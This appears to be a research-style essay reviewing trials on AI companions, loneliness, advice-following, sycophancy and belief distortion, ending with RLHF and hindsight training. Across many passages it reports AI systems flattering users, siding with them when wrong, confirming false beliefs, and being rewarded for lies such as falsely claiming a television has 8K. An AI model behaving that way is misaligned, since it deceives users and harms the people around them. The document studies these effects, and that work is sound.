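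The advantage of complaints disappears completely if AI can manufacture them too. A rival company might send in false ones, or a companion might encourage grievances because angry residents talk for longer. Suppose AI decides half of all reports, and makes half of those satisfied and half complaints:

- A complaint has a probability of 60 percent if the scheme is bad and 35 percent if it is good, a ratio of 1.71.
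- A satisfied report has a probability of 65 percent if the scheme is good and 40 percent if it is bad, a ratio of 1.63.

If AI decides nine-tenths of reports in the same way, both ratios fall to about 1.1.

When real complaints are already rare, a few false ones can make complaints much weaker evidence of a bad scheme. Suppose AI turns 85 percent of reports into satisfaction and 5 percent into complaints, whatever residents experienced, so that only a tenth of reports reflect their lives. The chance that a report is a complaint is then 12 percent under a bad scheme and 7 percent under a good one, and the ratio between the two falls from 3.5 to 1.71. Someone might therefore protect a bad scheme without silencing its critics, by adding invented complaints until the council stopped believing any of them. Real residents would then be disbelieved, as people often have been because of prejudice.

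The council can resist this by asking for complaints it can trace. A complaint such as "Nobody came to my door between the third and the tenth of March" comes from a particular address, where a nurse can go and ask about it, whereas "The companions are ruining this town" could come from anyone.

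## Can AI make people want something without making their lives better?

The more easily AI can make people feel satisfied without improving their lives, the less we can rely on their reports of satisfaction. If a companion could make residents want its company but could not make them feel that their lives were going well, the council could disregard their attachment to it and rely on what they said about their lives. Several randomized trials give some idea of whether this would work, because they measured both what people want from AI and how they are doing.

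### Liking, wanting and benefiting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (taking pleasure in it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he has stopped enjoying. People can also like and want something that does them no good, such as refined sugar, in Railton's example.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether AI can separate liking from wanting. They needed to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user without changing its other abilities. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before choosing its next word. The researchers trained an additional list, called a steering vector, for the open model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding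 it to the model's internal numbers at one layer made the model joke more, talk about itself, express feelings and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

To find this vector, they used about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a reserved reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the reserved one more likely. They could also add or subtract half of it, which gave them five versions of the model, from most reserved to most friendly. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a style it has only been instructed to adopt, but simulated users had little success talking the steered model out of its style.

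The more strongly the vector pushed the model towards a relationship, the more the model also told people what they wanted to hear, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### A month with warmer and colder models

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to talk to an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions about a month later.

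The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants rated | Average difference, warmer minus colder | How it changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The warmer models' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no reliable difference) | Little change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over, called separation distress | +6.0 | Rose with every version, and faster with warmer ones |
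| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with every version, and faster with warmer ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end, allowing for answers at the start | Measured only at the start and end |

The warmer models' lead in engagingness shrank because, over time, people found them less engaging and the colder ones more engaging. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have found a lead almost three times as large as the one at the end. People liked the model with half-strength warmth best and became most attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical AI model released in 2025 was only slightly less warm than that.

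Sadness at the end of a week is an imperfect measure of wanting. Attendance would not have been a better one, because the researchers paid participants to come back. They also tested behavior by letting participants choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. After a month, 44 percent of participants did so, and the odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to their AI only once. But on average, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to the warmer models than to the colder ones, so the behavioral evidence is weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

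Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings changed, and found that 23 percent came to want the AI more while liking it less. About a quarter of participants would have shown this pattern if liking and wanting had each drifted up or down at random, so the comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer model instead of a colder one, one extra person showed the pattern. When the warmer model also discussed personal matters, as a companion would, there was one extra person for every 11.

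This attachment came with no measurable improvement in people's lives. Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The difference in emotional health between people using warmer and colder models was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Even a gain of 0.05 would move a typical participant only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better just after talking to a warmer model, but this effect shrank over the month.

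This is strong evidence that warmth added little or nothing over four weeks. It is weaker evidence about AI conversation as a whole, because everyone in the main trial talked to an AI. The closest thing to a group without AI was people who had a single conversation, and participants were not randomly assigned between the studies. Compared with the single-conversation group, people who had discussed personal matters for a month were no better off emotionally, and people who had discussed policy were slightly better off.

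In the main trial, where the comparison is fair, people who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). They had also found their conversations more engaging at first.

### Following an AI's advice

People may act on an AI's advice after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people advised on personal matters said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5 percent said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions.

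Participants did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60 percent followed the chatbot's advice even when acting on it would be hardest to reverse or have the largest consequences. Giving the chatbot personal information about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. The personal-problem group's combined well-being score was 0.02 lower than the hobby group's, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so personal advice had apparently improved well-being no more than talking about a hobby.

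The people who said they had followed the advice did show larger gains in well-being than those who had not, by 0.11. It is tempting to conclude that the advice worked for anyone who took it, but participants decided for themselves whether to take it. An invented example shows how useless advice could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 people receive it, and half of them are having a good month for other reasons:

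| | Followed the advice | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Having a good month | 45 | 5 |
| Not having a good month | 30 | 20 |
| Share having a good month | 60% | 20% |

People who follow the advice are three times as likely to be doing well, but only because people who are doing well have more energy to try things. Luettgau and colleagues mention motivation as a similar cause, since people who are ready to change their lives may both take advice and feel better. They add that some participants may have reported both because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. The control group is another reason for doubt, because people in it who followed suggestions about their hobbies also gained 0.17 more than those who did not. The gap therefore does not seem to depend on getting help with a personal problem.

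The trial does not quite rule out a benefit from following the advice, because the control group also received suggestions, about hobbies. If those suggestions did nothing, then personal advice can't have done much. About three-quarters of people followed it, so even a group difference of 0.04, the top of the interval, would mean a gain of only about 0.05 for each follower. But if acting on either kind of suggestion raised well-being by 0.11, this trial could not have detected it. Only 16 more people in every hundred followed advice in the personal group than in the control group, so the two averages would differ by less than 0.02. A third group that had no conversation would have helped to separate these possibilities.

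Without such a group, it is also hard to say whether anyone was harmed. Between 6 and 8 percent of people in each condition developed more symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. People who had talked about hobbies got worse about as often as those who had received personal advice, so there is little reason to blame the advice.

### Trials that found benefits

Other trials found that talking to an AI does help with loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to chatbots with different personalities. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness and a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect. After 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, people felt less lonely, by about as much as those who had talked to another person. Participants who had such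 a conversation every day for a week also benefited. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the relief came largely from feeling heard.

Feeling relief after a conversation doesn't necessarily make someone less lonely over time. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, researchers asked 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another new student they didn't know, or writing a one-sentence daily journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students were in a less negative mood after using it than after journaling. But only the students who had texted a person were less lonely at the end. The comparison was not entirely fair to the chatbot,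 because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also notes in its review that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The best case for a lasting benefit comes from an app designed to produce one. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 486 American students access to Flourish, an app with a chatbot called Sunnie, while the others carried on as usual. Sunnie asks students how they feel, talks it over with them and suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment, going for a walk or writing down three good things.

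After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive moods, a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience than students without it. Their scores for flourishing, which includes aspects of life such as purpose and relationships, held steady while the other group's fell. The gap in positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Loneliness fell in both groups, as one would expect when new students make friends, but it fell faster among those with the app. The app did not measurably affect negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

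These results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers measured eight main outcomes, and a strict correction for that many tests would leave none of the differences in trend statistically significant. That correction is probably too harsh, since the outcomes overlap and most of them moved in the same direction. A bigger problem is that the other students got nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from getting attention or expecting to improve. About a third of the students missed at least one survey. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third owns shares in it, although colleagues without such ties ran the recruitment and data collection.

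Chatbots built for treatment may do more for people who are already ill. The review *The Digital Mirror* cites Heinz and colleagues' trial of 210 patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Those who used a therapy chatbot for a month improved more than those on a waiting list. This result is more relevant to a patient with a diagnosis than to a resident who would like some company.

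Evidence about older people is thinner. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a pilot program in New York that gave nearly 1,000 older adults an AI chatbot and reported a fall in loneliness. The Flourish trial shows why such a result needs a comparison group. Some of the improvement in that trial happened without the app, so anyone who had followed only the students with the app would have credited it with too much.

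### Starting AI conversations and stopping them

In a much larger trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as before. Osmonbekov gives the number of participants as 12,365. At the end, those assigned to the conversations were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant.

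Before the experiment began, the researchers published a *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) that described two possible outcomes. Talking with AI might help people sort out their feelings and give them more to bring to their friendships, or it might encourage them to brood and replace time with other people. Committing to the measures in advance made it harder to choose an explanation to fit the data. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, and leave people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

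Many of these participants might never have chosen to talk to an AI every day, and people who seek out such conversations could get more from them than people who are assigned to have them. Another trial studied people who already used AI by choice. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using AI again. They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing.

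Most of them had used AI for work and other practical tasks, not for company. They reported asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. In the town, a companion that explains a gas bill well may remove a resident's reason to knock on a neighbor's door, and neither the resident nor the neighbor would think of this as a drawback of the companion.

Participants in both trials knew what they had been assigned to do. Anyone who believed that AI makes people lonely could have felt or reported what they expected, since expectations can change even how much heat hurts. Expectations are less likely to affect counts of dinners and meetings than ratings of loneliness, although participants reported those counts too.

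The longer studies have not assigned people to use AI or avoid it. 404 Media describes one that surveyed more than 2,000 people every few months for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. PsyPost adds that loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to more loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, though, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them did not make people feel less connected. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions. A bereavement or a move to a new town could lead someone to use a chatbot and also leave them lonelier months later.

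### Is well-being harder to manufacture than wanting?

The Kirk trial offers some support for the idea that AI can make people want something without making their lives better. A month with a warmer model changed how attached people were, what they expected to want in future, and how likely they thought it was that AI is conscious. Their well-being scores did not rise, though they should have if the model had made people more positive about everything.

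The trial also offers evidence on whether AI changes what people count as companionship. Standard loneliness questionnaires ask how often people lack companionship. Someone who starts to count an AI as a friend could answer "never" although nothing else in their life has changed. Participants with warmer models came to see the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points out of 100. But their social health improved by at most about 0.1 standard deviations and perhaps not at all, which means that few of them can have redefined companionship enough to change their answers much.

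A more ordinary explanation for the gap between wanting and well-being is that the conversations took up less than 1 percent of participants' waking time. Questions about the AI covered only those few minutes, while questions about loneliness covered participants' whole lives. People who followed a short radio serial every weekday for a month might also be sorry when it ended without being any happier in general, but that wouldn't show that their happiness was hard to influence. A companion that talks to a resident for three hours a day has far more opportunity to affect how he sees the rest of his life.

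In most of these trials, the AI also wasn't trained or instructed to raise well-being scores. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector to produce relationship-seeking behavior, and Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to give advice. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI changed people's beliefs substantially because it was instructed to. The lack of improvement in well-being scores is therefore weak evidence about what an AI could do if raising them were its goal.

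Flourish comes closest to a system with that purpose, and it raised some scores. For six weeks the app had students name their feelings and look for good moments, and then they answered a questionnaire about good feelings. Their days may have become better, or they may have had much the same days and remembered the good parts more easily when asked. If noticing good moments makes a day more enjoyable, that is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that anything else about the student's life improved.

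Self-reports can also hide changes that cancel out. If a companion led a resident to see fewer friends and expect less from friendship, the loss might lower his well-being score by 0.1 standard deviations while the lower expectations raised it by the same amount. A questionnaire would then find no effect, even though he saw fewer friends and valued friendship less. The increase in loneliness in the French trial is therefore more informative than the lack of an effect in the British trials. It also deserves extra weight for the same reason that residents' complaints do when AI mostly produces satisfaction, unless the participants expected AI to be bad for them.

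The other large unknown is what happens over longer periods. The longest of these randomized trials lasted six weeks, and a person who has had a companion for a month still clearly remembers life without it. Adaptive preferences probably take much longer to form. Liking may also keep changing. If the warmer models' lead in liking had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about two more weeks, but nobody knows whether the attachment would have faded too.

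A direct test would compare two AI companions over a year or more. Developers would reward one for raising people's scores on a well-being questionnaire and the other for helping people eat properly, sleep and see their friends. Researchers would separately record how people in both groups ate, slept and socialized. If the scores rose equally but only the second group's habits improved, that would show that it is easy to raise well-being scores without improving people's lives. In the meantime, the council should make sure that nobody rewards the companions for the same scores it uses to judge them.

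The council's own trial would count against the companions if most residents asked to keep their visits after a month of having them back, but the council should be careful with that result too. Residents would be telling the council what they want, and a charming visitor can make people want something just as a charming machine can. Sometimes wanting is a good guide. In the two-week student trial, only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and they were also the most likely to carry on after the study ended. The residents' requests would be much stronger evidence if those who made them had also become less lonely during the month.

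## Do people recognise harm from AI-guided beliefs and choices?

If a companion makes a resident's life worse, he will usually experience some sign of it, such as a lonelier month or a friend who stops calling. He can use the sign to correct himself only if he notices it and traces it to the companion. Researchers trace such effects by comparing groups of people, but he can observe only his own life. Regret, the feeling that another choice would have turned out better, is the closest he can come to such a comparison. Records of real conversations with AI give some idea of when people feel regret.

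### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for three ways in which an AI can lead someone astray, and illustrate them with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

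- **Distorted beliefs:** the AI leads the person to think that the land is poor scrub, when endangered species live there.
- **Distorted value judgments:** the person knows what lives there and cares about it, but the AI pressures them into putting economic needs first.
- **Distorted actions:** the person wants to protect the forest, but submits a public comment that the AI wrote and that does not express their view.

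In the last two cases, the standard is the person's own values, so the study examines whether AI leads people away from those values, not whether the values are right.

A transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. A small AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code. A larger model then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". In a test on 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human's exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time. To protect privacy, AI models grouped and summarized similar conversations so that nobody read the originals.

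Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's own summary reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. An AI companion would have many conversations about these topics.

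### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

The researchers also looked for distortion that had actually occurred, and found signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600 conversations. Typically, someone had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had written or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients had rejected or blocked the sender.

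Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Some people had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them. They had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money as a result, but most continued to hold their beliefs.

Part of the explanation may be that a message gets a reply from someone the AI does not control. But someone who believes in a conspiracy can interpret that reply as support for the belief. If a man accuses his sister of spying on him and she stops speaking to him, he can take her silence as proof. Sharma and colleagues describe users who treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, until nothing could count against their theory. These users suffered bad consequences, but they could blame the conspirators. The AI that had confirmed their belief was also available to help them interpret those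 consequences.

However, the contrast partly comes from the study's definitions. An action counted as distorted only if the user expressed regret, resentment or a sense that it had not reflected their own judgment, and connected this to the AI. A false belief could count without any regret if the user stated it with new conviction or acted on it. The study therefore doesn't measure what share of people regret sending AI-written messages, because it did not count senders who were happy with the result or kept their regret to themselves. It also doesn't measure how often people abandon false beliefs. It does show that someone can suffer serious consequences from a false belief without coming to doubt it.

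### What the ratings can and can't show

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8 percent had a thumbs up. For every kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs up more often than average, so users' immediate ratings did not reveal the risk.

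Where distortion appeared to have occurred, the ratings depended on the kind:

| Kind of distortion | Signs that it occurred, December sample | Could it count without regret or disavowal? | Thumbs-up rate where it occurred, rated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% of conversations | Yes | Above average |
| Value judgments | None found | No | Below average |
| Actions | 0.018% of conversations | No | Below average |

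Anthropic takes this as evidence of a gap between how people see such conversations at the time and how they experience them afterward. That gap may well exist, but the study did not ask the same people to rate a conversation both at the time and later. The definitions also explain much of the result. Someone who has just told an AI "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs up, while someone who has thanked it for opening their eyes probably will.

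The table includes a rating for distorted value judgments, even though the researchers found none in the December sample, because the ratings come from a different sample. People are more likely to rate a conversation that stands out, so unusual cases are more common in the rated sample, which could easily include kinds missing from the December one. In August 2025, for instance, about 1 percent of rated conversations showed signs of distorted beliefs, roughly 20 times the rate in the December sample.

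Even so, the rating for value judgments deserves little weight. When the researchers were developing the instructions for detecting such cases, they could not find any real examples to check them against, though they had confirmed examples for beliefs and actions.

The absence of cases also shouldn't reassure us. A value judgment counted only if the user adopted a value from the AI and then disowned it because of the AI's influence. Under the instructions, clarity or relief about the new view counted as a sign of genuine moral development. That rule is often sensible, since people do learn from conversations, but it means that the more completely an AI changes someone's values, the less likely the study is to detect it. A resident whose companion had thoroughly convinced him that family visits are a nuisance would look like someone who had thought the matter through.

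### Regret that comes later

The study examined each conversation separately, so it could detect regret only if the person came back to the same conversation and said so. Sharma and colleagues note that people may never return, or may not tell the AI if they do. They also compare this kind of harm to losing oneself in a relationship, which people may recognise only years later. They therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

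The method is also more likely to detect mistakes whose consequences appear quickly. Suppose 100 people send messages they will regret, and another 100 leave jobs they will miss. If 40 of the senders get an angry reply the same day and half of those tell the AI, the study finds 20 cases. The people who left their jobs may need a year to realize their mistake, and by then they will have moved on to other conversations, so the study finds none of them.

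Regret can also be wrong. A woman who refuses to lend her brother more money may regret it that evening, when he shouts at her, and be glad of it a year later. Like a thumbs up, regret on the same day is an early judgement. Regret is better evidence when the main consequences have arrived and the person can say what went wrong as well as how they feel. Some regret has little to do with values. The woman might be sorry about the shouting and still think she was right to refuse. Sharma and colleagues' instructions also draw this distinction.

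### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice to do nothing, such as not to apologise, may leave the user with nothing to regret, whereas a bad message might at least provoke a reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, where "sycophantic" means agreeing with or flattering people too much.

They first compared 11 AI models with people. The models approved of what users had done, or were thinking of doing, 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one example, in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park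 with no trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real conflict from their own past, with an AI that either took their side or did not. The table shows how the approving AI changed their answers, relative to the disapproving one:

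| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing one's own behavior. In the live chat, willingness to do so fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of the letters they wrote to the other person after disapproving replies, but in only 50 percent of those they wrote after approving ones.

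Participants showed little sign of noticing a problem. They rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to return for advice. They often called the approving AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less reason to think about what they might have missed.

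These experiments compared a flattering AI with one that disapproved, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from flattery. Criticism may have made some participants more apologetic than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral AI, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone later apologized. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the story, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been right.

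Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, and removed any approving language that remained in the neutral AI's replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of their effect came from the criticism their comparison group received. Flattery could still be harmful, because someone who is in the wrong may need to hear disagreement, and an AI that always takes their side will not provide it.

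### Harm that looks like someone else's fault

In their three-week main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants found the flattering AI more helpful than the others and felt that it understood them better.

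People who used the flattering AI were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so other researchers should try to replicate it. A further analysis suggests that participants were judging people against the AI. Those who used the neutral AI felt that other people understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the flattering AI, the gap was only 0.13 points.

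Someone in this position would probably find their friends a little disappointing, and the natural explanation would be that the friends had become less attentive. This is a guess about what participants thought, but few people would suspect that the conversations they had enjoyed most were the cause.

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions of the AI without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 54.6 percent still wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

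### Why flattery is hard to detect

Agreement can hide a mistake even when there is a definite right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to discover a rule about sequences of numbers, which was that all the numbers were even. If someone guesses that the numbers have to go up by two, a chatbot can mislead them with a correct example such as 8, 10, 12, which seems to confirm the guess, while 14, 4, 30 would show that it is too narrow. Of the participants who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent discovered the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess.

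People also don't necessarily prefer a more reliable AI when they have one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one version of a chatbot to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pressed for wrong answers to factual questions, this version was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the unmodified chatbot and 8.7 percent for a version instructed to agree. But when people discussed policy or worked on emails with these chatbots, they found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of their emails or to how often they changed their opinions. These tasks probably gave them few chances to catch factual errors, so they had little besides the chatbot's manner to judge it by.

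Some people eventually recognise the harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who decided its feedback was meaningless because it would support any position. Others realised their confidence had rested on flattery and began to doubt their work. Some valued the validation and said it had helped them.

A user can test an AI's support without waiting to be disappointed, by describing a quarrel in a new conversation as if he were the other person. If the AI clears both people of blame, its support is not evidence for either of them. Naveed and Fain used pairs of stories that told the same conflict from opposite sides to see how often a chatbot would clear both people.

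### Which errors come to light

Experience is most likely to expose an error that soon hurts the person who made it, in a way they can't easily explain by something else. Many of the errors that a companion could encourage are not like that:

| What the companion does | What happens | What people are likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an angry note, which the resident sends to a neighbor | The neighbor comes to the door, upset | The resident sees that the note was a mistake |
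| Agrees that the visiting nurse is stealing from him | He turns her away, and an infection goes untreated | He may blame the nurse for his illness too |
| Agrees with everything he says | His old friends seem less understanding | He thinks his friends have changed |
| Persuades him that family visits are not worth the trouble | He stops inviting his family and feels content | He sees nothing to correct |
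| Tells him he was right in an argument with his daughter | He never apologizes, and she is hurt | She thinks he has become stubborn |

In the last case, the harm falls mainly on someone who was not part of the conversation. The daughter knows she is hurt but not that a companion advised her father, and he may not realise she is hurt. Even if he were perfectly honest and observant about his own feelings, he might find nothing wrong. The companion can't alert him either, because it has only his account.

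Harm to people other than the user may be common. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort users' beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Those that could distort value judgments were most often about the character of people in the user's life, whom Claude sometimes called "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account. The study looked for signs of harm to users and left harm to other people for future work.

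The council could learn more by asking about particular decisions several months later. An interviewer could first ask a resident which friendships or family arrangements had changed, what he had done and what had happened next. Asking only afterwards whether he had discussed it with his AI companion would let him describe what happened before explaining it. With his permission, the interviewer could then ask the other person the same questions, since his daughter, for example, might remember an argument that he had forgotten.

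Interviews will not reveal harm that nobody can trace. No participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment could have known that a different AI would have left them happier with their friends, and the researchers discovered this only by comparing groups. The council could likewise compare residents whose companions usually agree with them to residents whose companions sometimes take the other person's side. It would have to include their families and friends, because otherwise a companion that kept residents happy but left their daughters worse off would seem better.

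## Can AI systems learn from consequences instead of immediate approval?

The council can use what it learns about consequences to decide whether to keep the companions, and their developer could use it to train them. Developers now train AI systems mostly on immediate approval, which people give before they know what an AI's advice will lead to.

### How ratings shape an AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps. First, evaluators compare pairs of conversations and pick the better one. Developers then build a reward model, a program that gives each conversation a score R, and adjust it until the scores predict the evaluators' choices:

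P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with equal scores giving 50 percent. The parameter β measures how consistently evaluators pick the conversation with the higher score. If β is 1 and A scores one point more than B, evaluators should pick A about 73 percent of the time. In the last step, the AI produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the AI's behavior close to the original. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the AI on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

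None of these steps depends on what happens after the conversation. That hardly matters for a joke, because the evaluator already knows whether it was funny. But if a resident asks his companion whether to sell his car, he can't know yet whether he will miss it. When he rates the advice that evening, he is partly rating his own forecast. The companion can get a higher rating by advising him better or by making him more optimistic, and training rewards both equally. If optimistic forecasts get good ratings, training will produce more of them, even if the companion has no intention to deceive him. This may help explain why Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

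### Rating the result

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose training AI systems on hindsight feedback, which evaluators give after they learn the consequences or see a simulation of them.

They start by defining what advice is worth to a person. Human utility is the total value of what happens to the person after the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = 0 to N

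Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the person does, and r is how good that is for someone with preferences θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a rating has to rely on an estimate. Liang and colleagues distinguish two:

- **Foresight value** is the average of U over the states of the world that the person considers possible after the conversation, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are.
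- **Hindsight value** is the average of U over the states that a world model considers possible. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen, and developers can keep the AI's sales talk out of its input.

The conversation can still affect hindsight value by changing what the person does, but it can't change the estimate of how well a given action turns out.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. In the experiments, buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that fails the requirement has a utility of −1. Buying the cheapest product that meets it has a utility of 1. If the assistant falsely claims that the cheapest television has 8K, and the customer is 90 percent sure that this is true, the two estimates disagree about which reply is better:

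| Assistant's reply | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "The cheapest one has 8K" | Buys it | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

Training on immediate approval would reward the lie. RLHS proceeds as follows:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. The world model simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K.
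3. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the result compares this service with another and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred case.

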